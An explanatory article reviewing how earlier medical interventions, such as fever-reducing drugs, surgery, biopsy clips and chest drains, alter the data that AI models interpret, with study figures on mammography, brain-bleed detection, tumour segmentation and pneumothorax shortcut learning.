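# How AI systems should behave when earlier interventions have altered the data they interpret

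## What changes when an intervention comes before the data?

AI systems interpret data using regularities in past examples. If certain shadows on a chest scan accompanied a certain disease in thousands of earlier patients, a model fitted to those patients will apply the same association to the next one. This works as long as the new shadow has the usual cause, but often it does not. A surgeon may already have operated on the lung, for example. Earlier interventions can affect other kinds of data too. A doctor may have started treatment before a blood test, a website may have put the item a customer clicked on at the top of the page, or a software agent may have edited the file it is now inspecting.

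An intervention is an action, by a person or an AI system, that changes the thing a model later evaluates or the data about it. The intervention history is the record of which interventions took place, when, and on what. Data can be accurate and still mislead a model that lacks this history. Medicine has some of the clearest cases, since most patients have already received some intervention by the time their data enter a hospital's database.

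### Inputs, outcomes and missing cases

The most obvious change is to the input, the data that a model receives about a case. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, describe a hospital that screens for meningitis, a dangerous infection that can make blood pressure drop. Beta blockers, a common type of heart drug, also lower blood pressure, so a model that ignores prescriptions will treat a low reading in a patient on beta blockers as stronger evidence of meningitis than it is. Treatment can also hide signs of disease. *Let fever do its job* recounts how a published report described the supposed first case in a German COVID-19 outbreak as free of symptoms, when the patient had taken a drug for a fever.

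Treatment can also alter the outcome that a model learns to predict. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, point out that if doctors always treat some group of high-risk patients in time, those patients survive, and an algorithm fitted to survival will give their symptoms a low risk score. To measure this effect, they simulated an invented disease, SyntheticFlu. Patients deteriorate through either a rising temperature or a rising white blood cell count, and die if the measurement reaches the top of a ten-step scale. With no treatment in the training or test data, a standard statistical model ranked patients by risk almost perfectly, scoring 0.974 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it on data in which doctors treated only severe temperatures, and tested it on data in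 which doctors treated only severe white cell counts. The score fell to 0.510, although the disease worked exactly as before. The simulation is simplified, and treatment habits seldom change so completely. In a milder version, with a little treatment in the training data and none in the test data, the score was still 0.963.

Finally, someone's action may determine which cases enter the data. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of laboratory-confirmed diagnoses does not represent skin lesions in general, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) observe in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. For a similar reason, hospital records contain more data on sicker patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with severe illness had laboratory results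 on about five times as many days as the healthiest group, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A researcher who selects "patients with enough data" will mostly get ill ones. The decision to test can also be more informative than the result. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour at which staff ordered a laboratory test sometimes predicted death better than the result did, because a sample taken at an odd hour tends to mean that someone was worried about the patient.

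### When the model itself has intervened

A person intervened in all of these cases, but a model's output can have the same effects once somebody acts on it. If the altered data then return to the model or its successor, the result is a feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies these loops by which part of the process a decision changes. Its examples include a match for each effect that a person can have.

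| What changes | Someone else intervenes | The model's output intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| The input | A patient takes a fever-reducing drug before a nurse measures the temperature | A recommender system logs how long a user looks at items that it chose to display |
| The outcome | Doctors treat a high-risk patient, who survives | A lender charges a borrower with a poor score more interest, which makes default likelier |
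| The cases on record | Dermatologists sample only suspicious lesions | A lender observes repayment only from applicants whom the model approved |

A feedback loop can compound the error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant. A model estimates the patient's chance of survival at 9%. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose chance is above 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model estimates that similar patients have no chance of survival. A loop can also make a good model look bad. If an alarm for septic shock prompts doctors to give fluids and a steroid, and the treatment prevents the shock, the alarm is recorded as false.

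Pagan and colleagues point out that changing an outcome closes a feedback loop only if someone uses that outcome again, for instance to retrain the model. Even without retraining, a prediction can change what it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction.

### One reading, two meanings

Let X be the input, Y the true state of the case and A an earlier action. Most predictive models estimate P(Y | X), the probability of the state given the input. P(Y | X, A) is the probability given both the input and the action. The two are equal only if A provides no information about Y beyond what X provides.

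In an invented clinic, 30% of patients have an infection. The input is a temperature reading, and the action is taking a fever-reducing drug beforehand. Among infected patients, 10% of those who took nothing have a normal temperature, compared with 60% of those who took the drug. Among uninfected patients, 95% have a normal temperature whether or not they took the drug. We assume for now that infected and uninfected patients are equally likely to take the drug.

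Among 1,000 patients who took nothing, 30 of the 300 infected have a normal temperature, as do 665 of the 700 uninfected. The chance of infection after a normal reading is therefore 30 in 695, or 4.3%. Among 1,000 patients who took the drug, the uninfected again contribute 665 normal readings, but the infected now contribute 180, so the chance is 180 in 845, or 21.3%. The thermometer is accurate in both groups, but a normal temperature is much weaker evidence of health when a drug could have produced it.

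A model without access to A can only give a blend of these figures. If half the patients take the drug, P(Y | X) for a normal reading is 13.6%, which is too high for those who didn't take it and too low for those who did. The blend also depends on the share of patients who take the drug. It is 6.3% at a clinic where one in ten do and 19.9% at a clinic where nine in ten do. A model moved from the first clinic to the second would understate the risk by a factor of three, even though the disease, drug and thermometer are the same.

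The arithmetic assumes that the drug doesn't affect the infection. This is true of fever reducers, which *The cycle of infectious fever* describes as masking symptoms without curing the cause. An antibiotic that lowered the temperature by clearing the infection would change Y as well as X, so a normal reading would again be a good sign.

Airport screening in the 2009 influenza pandemic resembled this clinic fairly closely. Nishiura and Kamiya (2011), in *Fever screening during the influenza (H1N1-2009) pandemic at Narita International Airport, Japan*, examined nine arriving passengers with confirmed H1N1 influenza. Five had taken cold medicine containing a fever reducer, and a sixth was on an antibiotic. Only two of the nine had a temperature of 38 °C or more, one among the six on medication and one among the three on none. Fever was less common among those on medication, as expected, but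 nine passengers are far too few to establish a difference.

The weakest part of the example is its assumption that drug-taking is unrelated to illness. In *Diurnal variations of fever in children*, Beerenbrock, Möhler and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,890 temperature readings that German families had entered in an app. At nine in the evening, readings within an hour of a recorded dose of a fever reducer averaged 39.33 °C, compared with 38.55 °C for the rest. This is probably because parents give the drug to children with higher fevers. The one-hour window also included readings from just before the dose. The action is therefore evidence about Y. If half of the drug-takers in the invented clinic were infected, instead of 30%, a drug-taker with a normal reading would have a 38.7% chance of being infected.

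For the same reason, comparing P(Y | X, A) with and without the action does not give the action's effect. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a cardiovascular model built on the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders. For one example patient, a woman who smokes, the model gives a five-year risk of 11% if she is on blood-pressure medication and 8% if she is not. The risk is probably higher with medication because people who take it had a history of high blood pressure that the model left out, so these figures are no reason for her to stop. Estimating what would happen if she stopped requires prediction under intervention, which estimates the outcome if someone took or withheld a stated action. That takes either a randomised trial or causal assumptions. P(Y | X, A) is suitable for interpreting a reading that already exists, but generally not for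 choosing a treatment.

### Measuring performance

Suppose the clinic uses a raised temperature to flag infection. Sensitivity, the share of infected patients who are flagged, is 90% without the drug and 40% with it. The false positive rate, the share of uninfected patients who are flagged, is 5% in both groups. The drug therefore causes more missed infections but no extra false alarms.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. It is 88.5% without the drug and 77.4% with it. PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 3% of the untreated patients were infected, PPV would drop to 35.8%, even with the alarm working as before. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) shows that scores on several popular measures, including accuracy, also change with prevalence.

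AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half. The SyntheticFlu results use this measure. For the temperature alarm, AUC is 0.925 without the drug and 0.675 with it. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about a fifth of the cases to which it assigns 20% turn out to have the condition. Good overall calibration can hide errors within groups. If half the patients take the drug, a model that assigns 13.6% to every normal reading is perfectly calibrated across all patients with normal readings, but wrong both for those who took the drug and for those who didn't.

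Researchers compute all of these measures against recorded outcomes, which treatment may have altered. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that AUC and error rates are biased when doctors preferentially treat high-risk patients, unless the analyst adjusts for this treatment pattern.

### An action that someone can look up

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between label shift, where a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same; conditional shift, where the same disease looks different; and concept shift, where the link between features and outcomes changes, for example because doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria. The fever drug produces a conditional shift, except that it happens from one patient to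 the next within a single clinic.

An intervention that alters the data is a specific act that happened at a particular time, and there is often a record of it. By contrast, differences in how a disease presents in two populations may have no identifiable source, and Castro and colleagues hold that nobody can correct for them without strong assumptions about their nature.

Subbaswamy and Saria use such a record to remove a drug's effect from blood pressure readings. They assume that this effect is stable across hospitals while prescribing policy varies, so they estimate it from training data and subtract it from each reading. This leaves roughly the blood pressure that the patient would have had untreated. In a simulation, an ordinary model scored an AUC of 0.95 at the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.80 at another with different patterns of illness and prescribing. The adjusted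 model scored 0.96 and 0.97. The ordinary model also had the treatment as an input, but that was not enough, because it learned the training hospital's habits as a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data without being evidence of it.

The gain was smaller on real hospital records, where the task was to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers deliberately skewed the training data by discarding most treated patients who did not have sepsis. On unskewed data, the adjusted model reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.95 for the ordinary one. The simulations showed that adjusting with a poor enough estimate of the drug's effect is worse than using the raw readings.

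Records of actions also have gaps. *EHR2Trace* (2026), a system for converting hospital records, keeps dispensed drugs separate from administered ones because a patient may never have taken a drug the pharmacy dispensed. In the German fever data, a missing medication entry can mean either that the child took no drug or that a parent did not log it. Narita's quarantine staff did not systematically collect medication histories from the 1,049 passengers in their later, larger screening dataset.

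A system that lacks the history can still defer, which means withholding a final answer to ask for information, wait for new data or pass the case to a person. In the invented clinic where half the patients take the drug, asking a patient whether they take it changes their estimated risk from 13.6% to either 4.3% or 21.3%. If the clinic sends home everyone whose risk is below 10%, the patient's answer determines whether they go home.

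## How well does AI read scans of patients who have had surgery?

Surgery can change a scan in ways that resemble disease or hide it. When a surgeon removes a lump from a breast, the scar pulls nearby tissue out of line, as some cancers do. Doctors often leave a small clip at a biopsy site so they can find the site again. On a mammogram (a breast X-ray), a metal clip appears as a dense white spot that can obscure the tissue next to it, and a gel clip can look like a small mass. Removing a brain tumour leaves a cavity that may hold fluid, blood or air. Removing a kidney leaves a space where most of the scans used to train a model would show an organ.

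Surgery alters scans, as the drug altered temperature readings in the invented fever clinic. The drug caused only missed infections, but surgery can cause both missed disease and false alarms. The balance between these errors varies with the type of scan and the task.

### Mammograms after breast surgery

The most detailed figures come from Johns Hopkins, a US academic hospital, and are reported in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) examined 24,427 screening mammograms from August 2024 to February 2025, one per patient. The radiologists used Transpara 1.7.4-A, a commercial tool that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 98. Scores up to 42 count as low, 43 to 74 as intermediate, and 75 or more as elevated. The radiologists saw the score but made their own decisions.

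The researchers compared three groups: patients with earlier breast surgery, patients with a biopsy clip but no surgery, and a reference group with neither. Surgery included implants, reductions and lifts as well as the removal of cancers. The researchers followed patients for at least a year to find cancers that the radiologists had missed.

| | Reference | Earlier surgery | Clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
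| Examinations | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Cancers | 164 | 21 | 20 |
| **Elevated score** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 49.4% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| False positive rate | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| PPV | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| **Intermediate or elevated score** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 92.1% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| False positive rate | 35.6% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| PPV | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Tool marked the cancer itself | 86.6% | 81.0% | 80.0% |

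At the elevated threshold, the false positive rate more than doubled in both groups with altered breasts. Transpara's vendor tells users to expect 167 detected cancers per 1,000 elevated examinations. The radiologists detected 136 per 1,000 in the reference group, which is reasonably close, but only 49 per 1,000 after surgery. A radiologist who relied on the vendor's figure would overestimate these patients' risk more than threefold.

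Surgery may not explain the whole increase. Patients in the surgery group were eight years older on average than the reference group and more often had dense breasts, and the comparison does not adjust for either difference. Ambinder and colleagues do provide direct evidence that surgical traces cause some of the false alarms, showing that the tool marked a gel clip, a metal clip and a harmless scar that had not changed since earlier scans. But the scores on those marks were intermediate, from 49 to 72, and the researchers did not count how many elevated scores had a similar cause.

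### Why an elevated score means less after surgery

Bayes' rule shows how much prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate each contribute to the lower PPV. If p is the share of examinations with cancer, then among examinations with an elevated score:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × sensitivity / false positive rate

The left side is the number of cancers per false alarm. In the reference group, 81 of 164 cancers and 514 of 19,123 examinations without cancer had an elevated score, giving 0.158 cancers per false alarm and a PPV of 13.6%. In the surgery group, the counts were 9 of 21 cancers and 156 of 2,626 examinations without cancer, giving 0.058 cancers per false alarm and a PPV of 5.5%.

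The ratio therefore fell to 37% of its reference value. Slightly lower prevalence multiplied it by 0.93, lower sensitivity by 0.87, and the higher false positive rate by 0.45. If the reference group had the surgery group's false positive rate and nothing else changed, false alarms would rise from 514 to 1,136 and PPV would drop to 6.7%. Changing only sensitivity would lower PPV to 12.0%, and changing only prevalence would lower it to 12.8%. The false positive rate alone can thus account for about seven of the eight percentage points by which PPV fell. A hospital that adjusted its expectations only for how common cancer is among these patients would miss nearly all of the drop.

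Ambinder and colleagues conclude that an elevated score carries roughly half the usual cancer risk in altered breasts. Their own counts suggest the score is even less predictive, with about 40% of the usual risk after surgery and 36% with a clip.

### Does the tool still find the cancers?

The researchers describe sensitivity as "preserved" because the tool gave an intermediate or elevated score to 19 of the 21 cancers in the surgery group. This is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 97%, and one more missed cancer would have lowered the estimate by almost five points. If the true sensitivity after surgery were only 80%, the tool would still flag 19 or more of 21 cancers about 18% of the time. The data make a collapse in sensitivity unlikely, but they can't rule out a drop that would matter to patients.

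An AI tool can also flag an examination without finding the cancer in it. Transpara can mark at most two findings on each view of the breast, so if it marks a scar and a clip, it has no mark left for a tumour in the same view. The examination still gets a high score, which counts as a success if the patient has cancer, even though the tool has directed the radiologist to the wrong place. Ambinder and colleagues suggest that this limit might explain why the tool marked the cancer less often in altered breasts. They did not test this explanation, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

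False alarms can even raise measured sensitivity. Suppose the tool marks the cancer itself in 81% of cancer cases after surgery, and flags the remaining 19% as often as it flags women without cancer, which is 47.9% of the time. Its sensitivity for whole examinations would then be 81% + 19% × 47.9%, or 90.1%, compared with the 90.5% observed. The same calculation for the reference group gives 91.4%, compared with 92.1% observed. With so few cancers, the close match may be luck, but a tool could get worse at finding cancers after surgery in this way while its sensitivity for whole examinations barely changed. Researchers could investigate this by digitally erasing the cancer from a scan and checking whether the tool still flags it.

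The cancers that radiologists missed at screening are another reason for caution. They made up 10 of the 164 cancers in the reference group (6%) and 8 of the 41 in the other two groups (20%). MRI scans of high-risk patients found half of these 18 cancers. Women with earlier breast surgery probably have more of those scans, which may explain part of the gap. The tool gave 10 of the 18 examinations an intermediate or elevated score, but it marked the actual cancer in only three.

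A mammogram of a treated breast still contains useful information. Ogunlade, Dakkak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of Mammogram-Based AI Risk Model*, studied 96 women with earlier breast cancer whose latest mammogram looked clear, 32 of whom had another cancer diagnosed within a year. The AI model they tested estimates future risk and doesn't locate tumours. It distinguished those 32 women from the rest with an AUC of 0.824. The AUC was 0.790 for cancers that returned in the treated breast and 0.860 for new cancers in the other breast. A lower AUC on the treated side would be expected if scarring made that side harder to read, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

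### False alarms for bleeding after brain surgery

Many hospitals use software that alerts radiologists to possible bleeding inside the skull. Fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan, but so do surgical packing, metal and calcium deposits. The software performs well on head scans in general. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports an average sensitivity of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 4.7%.

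*False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* (Cardoso, Adly and colleagues, 2023) describes two patients whose scans the commercial tool Aidoc wrongly flagged as showing bleeding after surgery. In the first patient, Aidoc flagged packing material where a surgeon had removed a pituitary tumour, and missed what may have been a little real blood elsewhere in the brain. In the second, the bright area was probably the patient's known tumour, so surgery probably did not cause that false alarm.

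Larger studies give a rough idea of how common the problem is. In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022) ran Aidoc on 3,017 emergency head scans and counted 157 false alarms. Defects left by surgery or a stroke caused 37 of them (24%). Cardoso and colleagues cite this as the share caused by surgery, but it also includes strokes.

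The share of false alarms linked to surgery also depends on which patients a hospital treats. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital that has no neurosurgery department. Only 12 of the 247 false marks (5%) were on surgical material or thickened dura, the membrane around the brain. The study also excluded anyone with a head CT in the previous two months, which probably removed most patients who had just had an operation. Surgical material also caused few of the 101 false alarms in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*. In that study, a trainee radiologist missed a bleed remaining after an operation, and the AI caught it.

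None of these percentages is a false positive rate for postoperative patients. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many postoperative patients were not bleeding and how many of those the software flagged. Some evaluations don't report results for postoperative patients separately. One example is *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for 2,960 head scans.

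Two studies come closer to a direct comparison, and they disagree. Voter and colleagues ran Aidoc on 3,605 head scans. *Deep learning in neurosurgery*, a review, reports that earlier neurosurgery was among the patient features that reduced Aidoc's accuracy in that study. AuntMinnie's *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?* reports that the tool missed 27 bleeds and made 74 false alarms, 77% of them caused by harmless bright findings.

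By contrast, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, found no drop in performance on postoperative scans, even though the developers of their tool, VeriScout, had excluded such scans from its training data. The test included 45 postoperative scans, 25 of them without bleeding. A tool that wrongly flags 11% of scans without bleeding would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 25, so this result is reassuring only about very large drops in performance.

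In the same study, bleeding was present in 20 of the 45 postoperative scans (44%), compared with 59 of the other 482 (12%). If a tool had a sensitivity of 92% in both groups, and a false positive rate of 4% in ordinary patients and 8% after surgery, its PPV would be 76% in ordinary patients and 90% after surgery. The false positive rate doubles, as it did in the mammography study, but an alarm is more likely to be right after surgery because bleeding is so much more common. A correct alarm may still not be useful, since some blood is normal after an operation and a surgeon mostly wants to know whether there is more than there should be.

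The study also found that the hospital's radiologists missed some bleeds because they attributed small amounts of blood to the recent surgery. Knowing about earlier interventions helps a reader dismiss false alarms, but it can also lead them to dismiss real abnormalities.

Drug treatment for a stroke can cause similar confusion. Before treatment, doctors inject a contrast dye to make blood vessels visible. Some of the dye can leak into the brain and remain there, looking like blood on a scan. Olsen and Ginat (2025), in *Assessment of commercially available artificial intelligence software for differentiating hemorrhage from contrast*, ran Aidoc on 45 scans taken after clot-dissolving treatment, using a special type of CT to establish which bright areas were blood. Aidoc flagged 15 of the 29 scans with bleeding and 8 of the 16 with only dye. Its AUC was 0.51, barely above chance, so a flag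 on these scans was almost no evidence of bleeding. The tool would do better across all treated patients, because the study excluded 53 scans with no bright areas, which are presumably easier, but doctors would most want help with the difficult scans.

### Outlining what remains of a brain tumour

After surgery to remove a brain tumour, doctors need to know how much of it is left. Segmentation software outlines the tumour on an MRI scan, and researchers usually evaluate the software with the Dice score. If S is the region the software outlined and T is the region an expert outlined, the score is 2|S ∩ T| / (|S| + |T|), or twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

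In *Automatic and Standardized Surgical Reporting for Central Nervous System Tumors*, Bouget, Faanes and colleagues (2025) trained separate models for scans before and after surgery, using data from thousands of patients. The average Dice score was 0.87 for the main tumour before surgery, 0.70 for tumour remaining afterwards and 0.77 for the surgical cavity. They also report that the best scores in the 2024 BraTS segmentation competition, which had just added postoperative scans, were 0.76 for contrast-enhancing tumour (the part that a contrast agent brightens) and 0.71 for the cavity. They do not consider any of the postoperative tasks solved.

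Tumour size explains part of the drop. The tumours in the preoperative data averaged 30 millilitres, and the remnants averaged 5. If each were a sphere and the software drew its outline one millimetre too far out all the way round, the Dice score would be 0.92 for the large sphere and 0.87 for the small one. Remnants are often scattered fragments, which lowers the score further. A lower Dice score after surgery therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the altered tissue made the model's outlines less accurate.

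There are good reasons to think that surgery makes scans harder for AI to read. Cepeda, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *Postoperative glioblastoma segmentation*, explain how their experts distinguished remaining tumour from blood in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Both are bright on a scan taken with a contrast agent, but on a scan taken without it, blood is bright and tumour is dark, so the reader has to compare the two scans. Even experts find this hard. Their outlines agree very well before surgery but poorly just after it, so the standard for judging the software is less reliable too.

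A model trained only on preoperative scans has a more basic problem, because its training data contained no surgical cavities and it has no label for one. DeepMedic, one of the older models in the comparison by Cepeda and colleagues, can label a region only as swelling, dead tissue or enhancing tumour, so it must either give a cavity one of these labels or leave it unlabelled. Their own model was trained on scans from before and after surgery, but it uses one label for both the dead core of an untreated tumour and the hole that a surgeon leaves. Someone has to know whether the patient has had the operation to tell which of the two the label refers to.

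Further training on postoperative scans has limited benefit. *Deep Learning-Based Automated Post-Operative Gross Tumor Volume Segmentation in Glioblastoma Patients* (Muthusivarajan, Celaya and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model that started from preoperative BraTS data and reached a Dice score of 0.64 for the cavity, whereas preoperative models score around 0.9 on preoperative tumours. The paper's own model, trained only on postoperative scans, reached 0.86, but its task was easier because it outlined the cavity and any remaining tumour as a single region. The dataset had only 82 scans from 23 patients, and the researchers treated each scan as independent, so scans of the same patient may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

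Scores also vary with the choice of test scans. Cepeda and colleagues give a Dice score of 0.761 for enhancing tumour in their summary, but 0.60 across their whole validation set of 52 scans from outside hospitals. When a surgeon has removed all visible tumour, the software's outline has nothing to overlap with, so researchers often score those patients separately. The model was right 92% of the time on the simpler question of whether any tumour remained, using a cut-off of 0.1 cubic centimetres. Doctors may find that result more useful, but it doesn't cover later scans, on which treatment can produce pseudoprogression, a temporary change that looks like tumour growth.

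### Vision-language models and unexpected anatomy

Unlike the single-purpose tools discussed so far, vision-language models answer written questions about images of any kind, and their broader knowledge might help them interpret unusual anatomy. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AdversarialAnatomyBench, a benchmark of 100 images of rare anatomy, such as a sixth finger or two kidneys fused into one, and 100 images of typical anatomy for comparison. The questions are simple, such as how many kidneys are visible or which side the heart points to.

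Across 25 models, mean accuracy was 71% on images of typical anatomy and 28% on images of atypical anatomy. GPT-5 scored highest on the atypical images, at 44%, down from 80% on the typical ones. The average for three medical students fell only from 91% to 83%. The models' wrong answers mostly described typical anatomy. When the image showed a single fused kidney, they reported two kidneys 96% of the time.

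The obvious remedies helped little. Mayer and colleagues told eight models that the image might show rare or non-standard anatomy, which raised accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven of them and lowered it by 6 points for the other. Giving three models more time to reason changed their accuracy on those images by no more than 4 points. When models could answer "unsure", they did so no more often for atypical images, which they usually got wrong, than for typical ones (2.5% versus 3.1%).

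This is only indirect evidence about surgery, because the variants in the benchmark are natural. A patient who has lost a kidney to surgery may have clips and scars that help a model recognize the operation, and medical texts may discuss removed organs more often than fused ones. Models might therefore do better on surgical patients, but they might also mistake the clips for something else. The leading models tested date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the exact figures probably don't describe current systems.

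Giving a model the patient's surgical history may not fix the problem. When Mayer and colleagues used benchmark prompts that wrongly led models to expect atypical anatomy, the models failed on typical images instead. Their answers followed the text more than the image. A model that reports one kidney after reading that surgeons removed the other may be right without using the scan, and if the record is wrong, its answer will probably be wrong too.

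## When does a model recognise the treatment instead of the disease?

Scars and clips can mislead a model by looking like disease. A treatment that looks nothing like the disease can also mislead it if the two usually appear together. When doctors have already treated most of the sick patients in the training data, and the treatment is visible on the scan, a model can score well by recognising the treatment.

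The best-studied example is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a plastic tube that lets the air out. On a chest X-ray, the drain is usually much easier to see than the air.

### How a drain becomes a shortcut

Hospitals often X-ray patients again after inserting a drain, so treated patients can make up most of the recorded cases. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) examined 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital. Drains appeared in 75% of the images with a pneumothorax on one side and in 13% of the images with no pneumothorax. On these images, a program that detected only drains would have an AUC of (1 + 0.75 − 0.13) / 2, or 0.81.

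The training labels record only whether each patient has a pneumothorax. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on those labels, and detecting drains reduces them a lot. A model that relied on drains alone would still miss untreated patients, so it usually learns something about the lung as well, but these patients are a minority and have less influence on the result.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a shortcut causes this problem only if it is both correlated with the label and easier to learn than the real signal. They trained a network on pairs of small pictures, either of which was enough to determine the label. The lower picture was always an item of clothing. When the upper one was a handwritten digit, which is easier to classify, the network relied on it, and blanking it out cut accuracy to 51%. Accuracy stayed at 99% when they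 blanked out an upper picture of a plane or a car, which is harder to classify than clothing.

In a 121-layer network, the answer on a chest X-ray settled after an average of 53 layers in a dataset where every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, and after 75 in one where none did. The healthy patients were the same in both datasets. This fits the idea that drains were easier for the network to recognise than the disease.

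### What the overall score hid

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) first drew attention to the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subgroups, so a model can do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. The researchers studied a public copy of CheXNet, a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and saw that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

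The overall AUC of 0.87 was in line with published results and did not reveal this gap. AUC averages over every pairing of a sick patient with a healthy one, so the largest subgroup of sick patients dominates it. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) tested CheXNet on a dataset in which 156 of the 195 patients with a pneumothorax had a drain. The AUC was 0.914 for those patients and 0.816 for the other 39. The overall AUC of 0.895 is almost exactly the average of the two, weighted by number of patients.

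Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' figures fit this rule less well. If 80% of cases had drains and both subgroups shared the same healthy patients, the overall AUC should have been 0.91. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses later labels that put the share of cases with drains in the dataset's official test images at 63%, which would give 0.88. The 80% figure may therefore be too high, but the gap between the two subgroups doesn't depend on it.

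PPV was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without, partly because there were fewer untreated cases. With a quarter as many cases, the same sensitivity and the same number of false alarms, PPV would drop from 0.90 to 0.69 even if the model ignored drains. The difference in AUC is better evidence of a shortcut.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports similar differences in models trained on CheXpert, a different X-ray collection, and tested on both collections.

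| AUC for pneumothorax | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Murali and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, trained on CheXpert and tested on ChestX-ray14 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images of the same kind, the gap on CheXpert narrowed only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08.

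### Why untreated patients bear the risk

An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but a treated one is usually harmless, and whoever inserted the drain already knows about it. The model therefore performs best on patients who already have a drain, for whom its alarm is least useful.

Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested whether CheXNet could distinguish X-rays of patients with an untreated pneumothorax from X-rays of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the size of the air gap. Even for gaps of more than two centimetres it was only 0.55, barely better than guessing. When only the patients with a pneumothorax had drains, AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. Drains were about equally common with small and large air gaps, so size doesn't explain the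 difference.

The researchers also tested CheXNet on 563 X-rays from an emergency department, where an early warning would be most valuable. None of the X-rays showed a drain. CheXNet's AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for the combined judgement of three trainee radiologists and 0.84 for three trainee doctors from other specialties.

### Do newer models still rely on drains?

Many newer models learn by matching X-rays to written reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), and five performed better on pneumothorax when the patients had drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so its performance had little room to drop in patients without drains.

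Pedersen and colleagues looked more closely at one of the six, MedCLIP. They trained simple classifiers on its internal features and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Unlike the comparisons in the table, this one split patients both with and without a pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. Everyone within each group had the same drain status, so drains couldn't help to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A model that relied heavily on drains could therefore still show a small gap.

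They also found that the classifiers' confidence rose sharply in MedCLIP's later layers, and interpreted this as a sign of a drain shortcut. However, confidence rose at the same point for patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, so the rise could equally reflect recognition of the disease.

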